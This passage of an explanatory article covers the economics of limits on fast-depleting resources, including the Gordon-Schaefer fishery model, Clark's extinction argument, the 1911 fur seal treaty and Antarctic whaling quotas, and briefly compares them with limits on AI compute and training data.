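# Quotas, caps and moratoria for scarce, fast-depleting inputs to AI development

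## How a profitable resource is exhausted, and the kinds of limit

Governments and industries have long tried to limit the taking of things that sell well and run out quickly. Limits on fur seals date from 1911, and later ones covered whales, cod, sturgeon and ivory. More recently, governments, companies and campaigners have tried or proposed limits on computing power and training data, both of which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need in very large amounts. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips running in data centres. Training data is the text, images and recordings from which developers build AI systems.

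The economic theory behind the older limits comes mostly from the study of fishing. It explains why people may destroy a resource they benefit from, and it gives a way to judge what a given limit can achieve.

### The fishery model

In 1951 a Canadian economist, Howard Scott Gordon, surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island for a government board. Lobster landings there had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, used his archive to trace how he turned that observation into a theory. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery considers what the average boat brings in, but not how much his arrival will reduce what the other boats bring in. Boats therefore keep coming until the average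 boat only covers its costs, and the surplus the fishing ground could have produced, which economists call rent, has been spent on unnecessary boats and traps. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called "depletion" or "overexploitation" was this loss of rent.

The cause is open access, where anyone may take from the resource and nobody can exclude others. Gordon called this "common property", which has caused confusion ever since, because a village that shares a pasture under its own rules also has common property, and the pasture may do very well. The economist Bishop, among others, has complained that modern economists wrongly treated such institutions as open access.

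Gordon's equations did not include time. In them, a larger catch meant a smaller stock, and extra fishing always increased the catch at least slightly. In 1957 the biologist Milner Schaefer added an equation for how a stock grows, and textbooks use the combined version. It has seven symbols. The right-hand column gives invented figures for a whale hunt, with money counted in whales to keep the arithmetic short.

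| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of animals alive | varies |
| K | number the environment can support without hunting | 200,000 |
| r | yearly growth rate of a small stock with plenty of room | 5% |
| E | effort: here, ships hunting for a season | varies |
| q | share of the stock that one ship catches in a season | 0.0005 |
| p | price of one animal | 1 whale |
| c | cost of one ship for a season | 20 whales |

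Each year the stock grows by rN(1 − N/K) and loses the catch, qEN. When N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the stock grows at nearly the full rate r. When N reaches K, the term is zero because deaths match births. Total growth is therefore small when there are few parents or almost no room for more animals, and largest at N = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace every year. For the whales it is 0.05 × 200,000 / 4, or 2,500 a year. According to Parent and colleagues, many international fisheries agreements of the 1950s adopted it as their goal.

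Open access leads somewhere else. The fleet's yearly profit is its revenue, pqEN, less its costs, cE, which is the same as (pqN − c)E. While the bracket is positive, more ships join. When it is negative, ships leave. The stock settles where the bracket is zero:

N = c/(pq)

Neither r nor K appears in that expression, so the number of whales that survive depends on the price, the cost of a ship and the ship's efficiency. The biology determines only how large a fleet the surviving whales can support. Anything that makes hunting more profitable, such as a higher price for whale oil or a better harpoon, leaves fewer whales.

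| Outcome | Whales alive | Ships | Yearly catch | Yearly profit, in whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest profit | 120,000 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 100,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Open access | 40,000 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Open access, price doubled | 20,000 | 90 | 900 | 0 |

Under open access, the fleet is twice the size of the most profitable one but catches a third fewer whales, and nobody earns more than a normal living. If the price doubles, the fleet grows and the catch falls by almost half. The most profitable herd is larger than the one that gives the biggest catch, because whales are cheaper to find when there are more of them.

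Real fleets do not settle this smoothly, because owners order ships in good years and cannot easily get rid of them in bad ones. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, built such delays into a model of whaling and argued that a fleet can easily overshoot, causing the whale population to collapse and then the business.

### When an owner would choose extinction

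Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, argued that giving the whales an owner would not necessarily protect them. In a 1973 article in *Science*, quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), he wrote that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", simply to maximise profit. He disagreed with a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery by Crutchfield and Zellner, which concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, whatever the interest rate.

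The reasoning treats a living whale as an investment. At half its natural size, with r at 5%, the herd of 100,000 whales yields 2,500 whales a year forever. If the owner instead kills them all at once and invests the proceeds at 8%, the income is worth 8,000 whales a year, also forever. The owner who exterminates the herd therefore earns more than three times as much, assuming that every whale costs the same to catch and that the price doesn't fall.

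That comparison omits a third option, which is to kill some of the whales and keep the rest. If the investment pays only 3%, killing the whole herd brings in 3,000 a year, still more than the 2,500 from keeping it all. But the owner does better by killing 60,000 and keeping 40,000. The invested proceeds then bring in 1,800 and the remaining herd yields 1,600, for a total of 3,400. Sparing one more whale is profitable only if the growth it adds to the herd exceeds the interest on the money it would fetch. That added growth approaches 5% a year in a small herd and never exceeds it. At 3% interest, it is therefore worth keeping a herd, although one well below the level of maximum sustainable yield. At 8%, the owner does best by killing every whale, because the interest is always higher than the added growth.

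So one condition for profitable extinction is that money grows faster than the stock. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, explain that an interest rate above r is enough if the cost of catching an animal never changes. Clark's general condition was stricter and required a rate above 2r, because a denser stock is also cheaper to hunt, which is a second return on leaving animals alive. The 8% in the example would not guarantee extinction under this condition, since 2r is 10%. Struben's version of Clark's blue whale case assumes a maximum growth rate of about 10% a year, so extinction would be certain to pay only if an owner could earn more than 20% elsewhere.

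The other condition is that catching the last animals is still profitable. In the standard fishery model it never is, because the cost of catching one whale, c/(qN), rises without limit as N falls. In the example, hunters lose money on each whale once the population is below 40,000. Sinn (1982) proved in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that under Gordon's assumptions about cost, extinction is never the best plan, even for a species that breeds very slowly. The fleet example is consistent with this result. At an 8% interest rate, a sole owner would keep about 62,500 whales. A higher rate would lower the number towards 40,000, the open-access level, which an owner who cared only about the present season would reach.

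Sinn also named two exceptions to his result. Some animals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, gather in herds or shoals, and catching them may stay easy until none are left. Many species may also need a minimum population to survive. If that minimum were 50,000 for the whales in the example, open access would reduce them to 40,000 and they would die out, without anyone having hunted at a loss.

Researchers dispute how often any of this happens outside a model. Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn answered Clark in *Science* in 2007 with data on two Pacific tuna fisheries and Australia's tiger prawn and orange roughy fisheries. As the University of Washington reported, they found that profits turn negative long before a stock is gone. They also found that once the fish had reached the target abundance, boats needed 20 to 30% less effort to land the same catch or slightly less. Clark, Munro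 and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the old fears were "regrettably, not baseless". Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment*, argued that nobody can presume extinction is the owner's best strategy, and that even with very slow growth and high interest rates, the most profitable stock may be larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

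The dispute was about two exponents in the formula for the catch, qE^αN^β, where E is fishing effort and N is the stock. α measures how the catch responds to extra effort, and β how it responds to a denser stock. The standard model sets both to 1. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never profitable at any interest rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of price, cost and interest makes it profitable. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton's group had itself estimated the sum at exactly 1 for one of its four fisheries. Munro and Sumaila were Clark's co-authors, so this is one side's account, but the mathematics is not in question. Ownership protects animals that become expensive to find much better than it protects slow breeders that are easy to find or very valuable. If the price of these slow breeders rises as they become rare, which the model leaves out,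 it may be profitable to hunt down even the last of them.

An owner also has little reason to count the value of a species to people who will never buy one. Economists call this existence value, and Munro and Sumaila point out that it is reflected in national laws and the international treaty on trade in endangered species. A public manager who counts it may preserve a stock that a private owner would harvest to exhaustion.

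### Caps, quotas and moratoria

A cap limits the total amount that people may take, make, sell or use in a period. For whales and fish, it is usually called a catch limit. A quota is one holder's share of a cap, and the holder may be a country, a company or a single vessel. A tradable quota is one that the holder may sell or lease. A moratorium suspends all taking or building for a set time or until some condition is met, so it is in effect a cap of zero.

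Setting the level of any of these limits takes more work than writing it into a treaty or a law. Gordon hoped that officials would one day use his equations for this, but in a 1954 letter he admitted that the model looked "pretty impractical", because nobody had the numbers to put into it. A cap set slightly too high can deplete a herd even if everyone obeys it. Suppose that the whalers' cap is 2,500 a year, the exact maximum sustainable yield, but the herd is 90,000 rather than the assumed 100,000. The herd then grows by only 2,475 a year, so the whalers take 25 too many. The next year's herd is a little smaller and grows a little less, so the gap widens every year. By the time the herd is down to 60,000, the yearly shortfall is 400.

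A moratorium avoids that calculation but requires another, of when to end it. In the simplest form of Clark and Munro's 1975 model, the best policy for any stock below its target is a complete closure until the stock recovers. For the whales, recovery from 40,000 to 100,000 would take about 28 years, and the model does not account for the crews' income during that time. Munro and Sumaila call such a policy "draconian" and think readers are right to feel uneasy about it.

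A cap can be set without dividing it into shares, as the Antarctic whaling limit was at first, but ships then race one another for the catch. With 100,000 whales and a cap of 2,500, fifty ships are enough to take the full catch, and all of them earn well. Their profits attract others. If a ship costs the same however short its season, newcomers will keep arriving until 125 ships are catching 20 whales each and breaking even. The herd still survives, but the rent disappears, as Gordon described. A fleet of that size also has a strong reason to press for a higher cap.

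Quotas end the race because a bigger boat no longer brings a bigger share. According to the University of Washington's account, Hilborn thinks managing a fishery for profit works only where such shares exist, because people who accept a few lean years then know they will own part of the recovery. Tradable quotas also let the operators with the lowest costs buy out the rest. Parent and colleagues describe them as the practical outcome of Gordon's argument. But someone must first hand out the shares, which are valuable gifts when the cap is profitable.

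Catches are hard to count under a cap because the people who know what a ship caught are on board and gain by reporting less. Inspectors cost money and may answer to the same government that profits from the catch. In the Antarctic, secret catches were large enough to make some fleets' official figures useless.

The last difficulty is outsiders, whom the limit does not bind. A successful limit makes this problem worse, because restricting supply tends to raise the price outsiders receive. The limited activity then moves to places, firms or products that the limit does not cover, which economists call leakage. In the fishery model, the higher price draws in more ships, as the doubled price did, and the extra ships are registered in countries that never signed the agreement.

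How well a government manages such a resource depends on its circumstances as much as on the rule it picks. In *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, Copeland and Taylor (2009) reduced those circumstances to three measures: the government's power to enforce, the degree of overcapacity, and the incentive to extinguish the resource. In the worst-placed group of countries, many people have access to the resource, the stock grows slowly, and the state has limited ability to punish cheating. Treaties on the high seas face much the same problems from the start.

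### Three senses of running out

Every limit on compute or data has to set a total, divide it among users, measure what they use, and deal with those outside the limit. The biology of depletion doesn't carry over in the same way, because "running out" means something different for each of these resources.

Whales run out because hunters kill the animals that would have produced future whales. A catch larger than the stock's yearly growth reduces all later catches, and a stock hunted to zero cannot recover.

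Factories make chips, so there is no breeding stock to deplete, and using a chip today does not reduce the number that a factory can make next year. In the whale example, doubling the price cut the catch from 1,600 to 900, whereas higher chip prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Capacity can still run short, because nobody else can use a chip that one company has bought, or the electricity that its data centre draws in a given hour, and the shortage lasts until someone adds more. A catch limit preserves the whale population, partly for the whalers' benefit, but a ceiling on chips, such as the ones the United States has placed on exports, saves none for later. Those who impose it want to affect what some people can do with chips, and they have to justify it on those grounds.

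Text is different again, because copying it doesn't use it up. A developer may still eventually use all the text it can find, and researchers have tried to estimate when. For limits, though, it matters more that whoever holds the text can withdraw access. A publisher can block the programs that collect its pages, charge for its archive, or forbid the use in its terms. Companies that collect pages against their owners' wishes are loosely in the position of Gordon's fishermen, because each keeps everything it copies but bears only part of the loss if the owners respond by shutting everyone out.

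## 1911 to 1939: fur seals and the first whaling quotas

Northern fur seals live mostly at sea but come ashore every summer to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. The United States acquired one group of these islands, the Pribilofs in the Bering Sea, when it bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. Whoever controls the beaches can decide how many seals to kill there, and which ones, but nobody controlled the open water, where ships from several countries nearly wiped out the herd.

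### Sealing at sea

In 1868 and 1869 rival companies killed as many as 329,000 seals on the Pribilofs. The US government then leased the sealing rights to a single firm for twenty years and capped the kill at 100,000 males a year. According to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and fisheries, the lease led the other companies to hunt from ships instead, an early case of leakage. The ship-based hunters sold 279,396 skins between 1872 and 1889. In the 1890s they killed more than 42,000 seals a year in the Bering Sea alone.

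Killing a seal at sea usually harmed the herd more than killing one on land. On the beach, sealers could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one adult male mates with many females. Sealers at sea killed mostly nursing females, whose pups then starved on shore. According to NOAA's *Fur seal harvest on St. Paul Island*, many other seals sank or escaped wounded, so the total number of deaths is unknown. The same page puts the Pribilof herd at 216,000 in 1912. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* reports that the conservationist Henry Wood Elliott had estimated it at about four million forty years earlier, though other estimates for the period are nearer three million.

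Two attempts to stop the decline failed. The United States claimed the right to police sealing outside its own waters, and an international tribunal rejected the claim. As *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* recounts, the tribunal then wrote rules based on little science, and sealing at sea increased. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a convention that could take effect only if Britain joined, but Britain refused, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

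### The 1911 treaty and its payments

All four governments signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* in July 1911, with Britain acting for Canada. They banned their citizens from killing fur seals at sea in the North Pacific above 30 degrees north. Any of the four navies could seize an offending ship, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. The ban exempted indigenous hunters in canoes carrying up to five people, as long as they used no firearms and were not working for anyone else.

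The three countries with breeding islands continued to kill seals on land and shared the skins. Each share was a percentage of both the number and the value of the skins, so no country could hand over only its worst ones.

| Seals killed on the islands of | US share | Russian share | Japanese share | Canadian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | none | 15% | 15% |
| Russia | none | 70% | 15% | 15% |
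| Japan | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The herd was so depleted that it needed a rest from commercial killing, which would leave few skins to share. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance and recovered the money later by keeping some of their skins. In any year when it stopped the killing altogether, it owed each of them another $10,000, also recoverable from later skins, with 4% interest. If an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals on its islands, it could suspend both the killing and the payments. Russia and Japan could close their own harvests only during the first five years. After that they had to kill at least 5% of their seals each year, within certain limits, so that they could not deprive the others of their shares by taking nothing.

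Congress halted commercial killing on the Pribilofs until 1917. The harvest then grew from 15,862 seals in 1923 to 95,016 in 1941. A 15% share would be about 2,400 skins in 1923 and 14,250 in 1941. The entire fleet at sea had sold an average of about 15,500 a year between 1872 and 1889. Canada and Japan could each expect nearly that many without paying for ships, as long as the herd kept growing. A country that resumed hunting at sea would have had a few good seasons, after which the others would have had no reason not to do the same.

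*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, says the treaty succeeded because the ban replaced open access with something close to sole ownership, and because sharing the skins left every party better off than it would be if the treaty collapsed. The chapter also describes a clause that let any party end the treaty nine months after an unresolved violation, but the 1911 text contains no such clause. The treaty bound all four countries for fifteen years, after which any one of them could end it for all four with a year's notice.

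Payments alone would probably not have been enough. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments can make all countries better off than they would be without an agreement, but do little by themselves to sustain cooperation, because no authority above the states can enforce a treaty. The four governments enforced the fur seal treaty by closing their ports to ships hunting seals at sea and refusing imports of any fur seal skin without an official mark showing that it came from a lawful land harvest. An outsider could still catch seals but could not legally sell the skins in London, whose prices the treaty used to value them. Needing agreement from only four countries also helped.

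The herd recovered at roughly 5% a year. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) describes an increase from about 200,000 to 1.5 million in about 40 years, achieved by protecting females and killing selected males on land. Later estimates put the 1950s peak higher, at 2.2 million.

The treaty lapsed in 1941, and under its 1957 successor the same four countries tried to manage the herd for maximum sustainable yield. Their scientists expected a smaller herd to breed faster, so sealers killed about 315,000 females on land between 1956 and 1968. Pregnancy rates among older females fell instead, and harvests did not increase as planned. Commercial killing ended in 1984. NOAA's most recent estimate for the Alaskan stock is 626,618 seals, 28% of the peak. Killing females explains the decline only until about 1980, and biologists have not established why the number of pups began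 falling again in the late 1990s.

### From island stations to factory ships

Whales never come ashore, so no government could own the Antarctic stocks as the United States owned the Pribilof beaches. But Britain had some control over them for about two decades, because whalers needed harbours to cut up the carcasses and Britain held the best islands. It charged for licences, limited the number of boats and banned the killing of calves and their mothers. The fisheries scientist Sidney Holt argues in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that these licences encouraged Norwegian companies to move out to sea. From 1925 they had factory ships with stern ramps, which let crews haul whole whales aboard in open water. Limits on land had helped to push whaling, like sealing, beyond the control of the government that imposed them.

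Manufacturers bought whale oil for soap and, once a tasteless version became available in 1929, for margarine. In the 1927/28 season, 17 factory ships and 61 catcher boats killed 14,000 whales and produced nearly a million barrels of oil. In 1930/31, 41 factory ships and 200 catchers killed more than 40,000 whales and produced 3.6 million barrels. Norwegian ships accounted for 62% of this and British ships for 30%. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, had warned in 1929 that expansion on this scale was "a real menace" to the stocks. It urged governments to take temporary measures without waiting for better science, but they had no treaty under which to do so.

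A fall in the price of whale oil curbed whaling sooner. The price dropped by more than half between the 1929/30 and 1930/31 seasons, mainly because the whalers had produced too much. The Norwegian companies had borrowed heavily to build ships and could not risk a loss, so they kept their entire fleet at home in 1931/32. Unilever, the soap and margarine company that dominated the market for whale oil, had advised them not to sail, but then sent out two expeditions of its own.

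### The companies' quotas

The companies concluded that they could make money only by keeping production well below 3.6 million barrels. In June 1932 they agreed on a catch limit for the coming season and gave a quota to each expedition, meaning a factory ship with its catcher boats. A company could sell or transfer its quotas, so the owner of a modern ship could buy the quota of an older one, which then stayed in port. Governments adopted transferable quotas for fish decades later.

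Norwegian companies wanted to base the quotas on how much oil a ship's tanks could hold. The British, led by the Salvesen company, preferred to use how much a ship could process. They also insisted on counting whales rather than barrels. Up to half of a whale's oil lies outside the blubber, and a crew could fill a quota in barrels by stripping the blubber, dumping the carcass and killing another whale. A quota in whales rewarded crews for getting more oil from each carcass.

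But a blue whale yields far more oil than a humpback, so the companies needed a common measure. They assumed a blue whale yielded 110 barrels and rated the other species against it. This became the blue whale unit, which governments used for the Antarctic catch limit until 1972. The table below lists the ratios they eventually settled on, with the yield each implies in the last column.

| Species | Whales per unit | Implied barrels per whale |
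|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 110 |
| Fin | 2 | 55 |
| Humpback | 2.5 | 44 |
| Sei | 6 | 18 |

The unit worked as a measure of oil but did not limit the catch of any one species. Gunners preferred chasing one blue whale to chasing two fin whales for the same oil, so blue whales supplied 80 to 90% of the units in the early 1930s. By the end of the decade fin whales supplied about as many units as blue whales, which allowed whalers to kill more animals under the same limit. A limit of 17,000 units would allow 19,550 whales if blue whales made up 85% of the units and fin whales the rest, but 25,500 if each species supplied half.

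The unit also removed a safeguard in the simple fishery model, where hunters stop once the remaining animals are too expensive to find. A fleet that covered its costs with fin whales could stay in the Antarctic and kill every blue whale it came across.

For 1932/33 the companies set the limit at 18,584 units, or about 2 million barrels at an assumed yield of 110 barrels per unit. They caught 16,985 units, which yielded an average of 116.4 barrels each, so for 1933/34 they raised the assumed yield to 115 barrels and lowered the limit to 17,074 units. The new limit was 8% lower in units but only 4% lower in expected oil, and it was still 89 units above the previous season's catch.

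### How the agreements fell apart

Unilever, which was both a whaling company and the main buyer of whale oil, broke with the second agreement, and cooperation between the Norwegian and British companies collapsed. The Norwegian companies had usually sold their oil to Unilever jointly, but then Lars Christensen's company contracted separately to sell Unilever its oil from the next two seasons. In 1936 another Norwegian owner, Anders Jahre, proposed a new agreement covering both countries' fleets, on the condition, unacceptable to Britain, that every whaling ship employ only Norwegians.

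Germany and Japan had meanwhile entered the industry. The German government wanted its own supply of fat, so it stopped Unilever from taking its German earnings out of the country and had the money spent on factory ships under the German flag. Holt counts nine German expeditions by 1937. Japanese companies bought an old Norwegian factory ship in 1935, obtained the plans of newer ones from British builders, and had five expeditions by 1939. Norwegian law forbade Norwegians to work on foreign whalers, but well-paid gunners ignored it. Norway sold much of its whale oil to Germany and enforced the law half-heartedly.

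Norway and Britain tried to buy Germany off, much as the fur seal treaty had compensated Canada and Japan. They planned to supply Germany with oil for several years at a price linked to that of vegetable oil, which would also have deprived Japan of its main customer. The plan failed, and two Norwegian companies sold their expeditions to Germany. In 1937/38 whalers killed 46,000 whales, more than in the peak season of 1930/31, but produced only 3.3 million barrels of oil because over 40% of the catch was now fin whales.

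Governments had little power to intervene. The 1931 Geneva Convention grew out of ICES's work and drew heavily on a 1929 Norwegian law. It protected right whales, calves and nursing mothers, set minimum sizes, and required governments to license whalers and collect statistics. It did not let governments set a catch limit, and it could not take effect until Britain ratified it in October 1934.

Another conference, in 1937, had the declared aim of restricting catches. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, called it "a total fiasco". Its main new rule banned factory ships from warmer waters, including the southern hemisphere north of 40 degrees south. This closed the breeding grounds to factory ships, but Holt thinks the reason was commercial, since whales lose much of their oil after leaving the Antarctic.

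In 1938 the United States proposed dividing the Southern Ocean into sectors, closing some and setting a catch limit for each of the others. It did so partly because the seal treaty had worked so well. Britain preferred a single limit divided among countries. The Americans objected to national shares on principle, and Norway opposed both national shares and limits by sector.

To win over Japan, the delegates lowered some of the minimum sizes. They also dropped proposals to ban selling ships to countries outside the agreement and buying oil from them, although an import ban had helped make the seal treaty work. Japan promised to comply after a year. At a London conference in July 1939 it was still promising to comply, and war broke out in September.

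### Price cartel or conservation?

Holt believes the companies and governments wanted to support the price of oil and keep others out, and used the language of conservation as a cover. His case is strong for the company quotas. The companies acted when the price collapsed, three years after ICES had warned about the whales. They chose a quantity of oil and converted it into a number of whales, and when the yield changed they converted it again. A limit meant to preserve the stocks would have needed some estimate of how many whales there were and how fast they bred, and nobody had one. Norway's employment law and the offer to Germany were attempts to exclude competitors.

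The Geneva Convention fits Holt's reading less well. ICES began work on it in 1926, well before the price of whale oil collapsed, and protecting calves or right whales did little to support the price. Holt accepts that some people sincerely believed the catches of the early 1930s were sustainable. He was not a neutral historian, having taken part in whaling negotiations from 1960, and he relied partly on his own notes and memories.

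A cartel can still protect animals, since it profits by taking fewer of them. Holt credits the agreements with holding production at between 2.2 and 2.5 million barrels a year until 1937, about a third below the peak. But the agreements covered only two seasons, and in the first the companies caught less than the limit. Production stayed down for three more years with no working agreement, so low prices may have limited it as much as the quotas did. This limited restraint ended when Germany and Japan built up their fleets. It came too late for the blue whale, whose share of Antarctic oil fell from more than 80% in 1930/31 to about half by the end of the decade.

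## 1946 to 1972: the Antarctic whale quota and the hidden catches

Whalers killed 1,799 whales in the Antarctic in 1943/44, compared with 46,039 in 1937/38, because the industry had lost most of its factory ships in the war. Europe was short of fats, and the chairman of Salvesen wanted to produce as much oil as possible once the war ended and leave conservation for later. Governments meeting in London in 1944 instead agreed to limit the Antarctic catch to 16,000 blue whale units a season. They took the unit and its ratios between species from the companies' agreements of the 1930s.

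Norway proposed a quota of 16,000, while the United States wanted 15,000 and Britain 20,000. Scientists from the three delegations defended Norway's figure, arguing that it was roughly half the 1937/38 catch and that the whales had probably increased during the war. Nobody knew how many whales there were. According to Holt, the Norwegian delegate later admitted that the number was "just a bit too much".

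### The 1946 convention

Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which first met in 1949 and kept the limit of 16,000 units. The commission needed a three-quarters majority of those voting to change the rules on seasons, minimum sizes, protected species, closed areas or the total catch, so four of the fifteen signatories could block any change.

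A country could exempt itself from a decision the commission had passed by objecting within ninety days. One objection gave every other member at least ninety more days to object. In 1955 the commission voted by 11 to 3 to lower the limit to 14,500 units from the 1956/57 season. The Netherlands objected, followed by Britain, Norway, Japan, Panama, South Africa, Canada and the United States. The whaling countries among them presumably did not want to obey a limit that a competitor could ignore. A country could also leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January.

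The convention forbade the commission to restrict the number of factory ships or set a quota for any ship, company or country. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, the convention's drafters included this rule to stop the established whaling countries from monopolising the whales. Another clause let any government issue permits to kill as many whales as it chose for scientific research.

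Every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. A government was supposed to report violations by its own whalers but had no formal way to report those by other countries' whalers. The convention also lacked the import ban that had helped enforce the fur seal treaty.

### The race

The limit applied to the Antarctic factory fleets as a whole. Each expedition reported its catch weekly to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway, which estimated when the total would reach the limit and closed the season for everyone on that date. A crew that waited for a better day or a bigger whale left more of the catch to other crews. Members of the commission called the resulting race "the Whaling Olympics".

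The table draws on the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics* (1963), which used the catches that governments reported. The totals include humpbacks.

| | 1946/47 | 1951/52 | 1955/56 | 1961/62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of season, in days | 121 | 64 | 58 | 117 |
| Catcher boats | 129 | 263 | 257 | 261 |
| Average horsepower of a catcher | 1,233 | 1,774 | 1,945 | 2,723 |
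| Blue whales | 8,865 | 5,124 | 1,611 | 1,118 |
| Fin whales | 12,877 | 20,520 | 25,289 | 26,438 |
| Sei whales | 2 | 32 | 276 | 4,749 |
| Total, in blue whale units | 15,304 | 16,006 | 14,874 | 15,253 |
| Units per catcher | 119 | 61 | 58 | 58 |

Between 1946/47 and 1955/56 the companies doubled the number of catchers and fitted them with much stronger engines. The larger fleet took a slightly smaller catch in less than half the time, and each boat brought in half as much as before. Gordon had described the same waste in the lobster fishery.

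Blue whales fell from 58% of the units to 7%. By the mid-1950s the fleets relied on fin whales, but crews still had a strong incentive to kill any blue whale they met. The commission tried to protect blue whales by opening the season for them later, and by 1955/56 it lasted only 33 days. Crews still reported catching more than a thousand every year. In 1960 the commission's scientists wanted a complete ban for two or three years. On the figures for 1961/62, a ban would have reduced the fleets' catch by about one unit in fourteen. The commission instead moved the opening date from 1 to 14 February, and the four whaling countries that were then members objected to that change too.

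Reopened grounds and sperm whales also kept the fleets going as the larger whales became scarce. In 1955 the commission reopened a sector of the Southern Ocean south of the Pacific, and in 1956/57 whalers took 40% of their catch there. Sperm whales did not count towards the limit, and the expeditions killed 4,743 of them in 1961/62, mainly for industrial oil.

### Dividing the catch

In June 1958 Britain proposed that the five countries with Antarctic factory fleets divide the catch limit among themselves. They had to negotiate outside the commission because of the ban on quotas. The Soviet Union, which had one fleet and had announced plans for several more, accepted 20% and promised to add no more than three expeditions in seven years. Norway, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands then spent more than three years arguing over the other 80%.

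Norway and the Netherlands both gave notice in the last days of 1958 that they would leave the convention unless the talks succeeded, and in mid-1959 they left. Japan also gave notice but withdrew it. Countries with several expeditions could keep one at home if the total catch fell. The Netherlands had only one, so it would not agree to any total until it knew that its share would pay for a whole season. At one point the other countries offered it a bonus of 80 units, and it held out for 90. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, believed that the Dutch company wanted the talks to fail so that it could go on hunting without restriction. The Netherlands eventually received 6% of 15,000 units, or 900. Its fleet caught 615 units in the season before the agreement and 457 in the season after it.

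In 1960 the commission suspended the catch limit for two seasons to bring the two countries back. It asked each whaling country to catch no more than its limit for 1959/60. The countries set their own maxima for 1961/62: 6,680 units for Japan, 5,100 for Norway, 3,000 for the Soviet Union, 1,800 for Britain and 1,200 for the Netherlands. These added up to 17,780, more than the commission had ever allowed. Whales were now so scarce that the fleets caught about 2,500 units less than that, despite a long season and more factory ship tonnage than at any time since the war.

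The five governments signed their agreement in June 1962, dividing a catch limit that had returned to 15,000 units. If a company sold a factory ship for further Antarctic whaling, a proportionate part of its country's quota had to go with the ship. Japanese companies began buying foreign expeditions to get the quotas, and these sales changed the national shares even before the first season under the agreement.

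| Country | Shares negotiated | 1962/63, after ship sales | 1964/65 | 1966/67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 33% | 41% | 52% | 46.6% |
| Norway | 32% | 28% | 28% | 22.9% |
| Soviet Union | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30.5% |
| Britain | 9% | 5% | none | none |
| Netherlands | 6% | 6% | none | none |

Japan could afford to buy ships and their quotas because its companies sold frozen whale meat at home, while the Europeans depended on the price of whale oil. The quotas were soon worth more than the ships, which the buyers often scrapped or used for something else. The Japanese government also stopped its companies from sending extra expeditions, which might have upset the quota talks. The number of Antarctic expeditions fell from 21 in 1961/62 to ten in 1965/66. The quotas therefore helped to remove surplus ships, as economists would expect.

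The agreed national shares did little for the whales because the total limit was far too high, more than the fleets could catch. In 1962/63, the first season with agreed shares, the fleets reported 11,306 units against a limit of 15,000, and only Japan filled its quota.

### What the scientists advised

The commission's scientists began warning about fin whales in 1954. They thought the whales could sustain a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units, but they expected the commission to reject so large a cut, so they recommended 14,500 as a first step. Holt thinks they were playing politics. Their evidence was also incomplete. They could estimate a whale's age from ridges on its baleen (the plates it uses to filter food) or from the wax plugs in its ears, but they did not know how many whales there were. In 1957 most of them called the catch "dangerously high" but conceded they had no conclusive proof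 of a heavy decline. The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper argued that without such proof they had no basis for recommending a cut. The whaling countries could cite his dissent year after year, and in 1958 all five objected to the 14,500-unit limit, which raised it back to 15,000.

In 1960 the commission agreed to appoint three specialists in population statistics from countries without Antarctic factory fleets, and promised to bring the limit into line with the scientific findings by July 1964. Holt, one of the three, was British but qualified because he worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The work took a year longer than planned, partly because the whaling countries were slow to provide £8,000 for it.

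Their report in 1963 was much gloomier than the earlier advice. Blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. If whalers stopped after one more season, the stock would grow in about 11 years to a size that could yield 20,000 whales a year. If they went on taking more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years.

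A patient sole owner would have closed the hunt until the whales recovered, because 20,000 whales a year starting in 11 years is worth more today than 5,000 a year starting now, at any interest rate below about 13%. This comparison leaves out the cost of idle ships and Clark's alternative of killing the remaining whales and investing the money. Holt came to believe that the industry was roughly following Clark's alternative, and that the negotiations served to make its decline orderly. But no company had a sole owner's choice, because a country that stopped hunting had no assurance that the others would stop too, or that it would still have a share when the whales recovered.

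| Season | Scientists' advice, in units | Limit | Reported catch |
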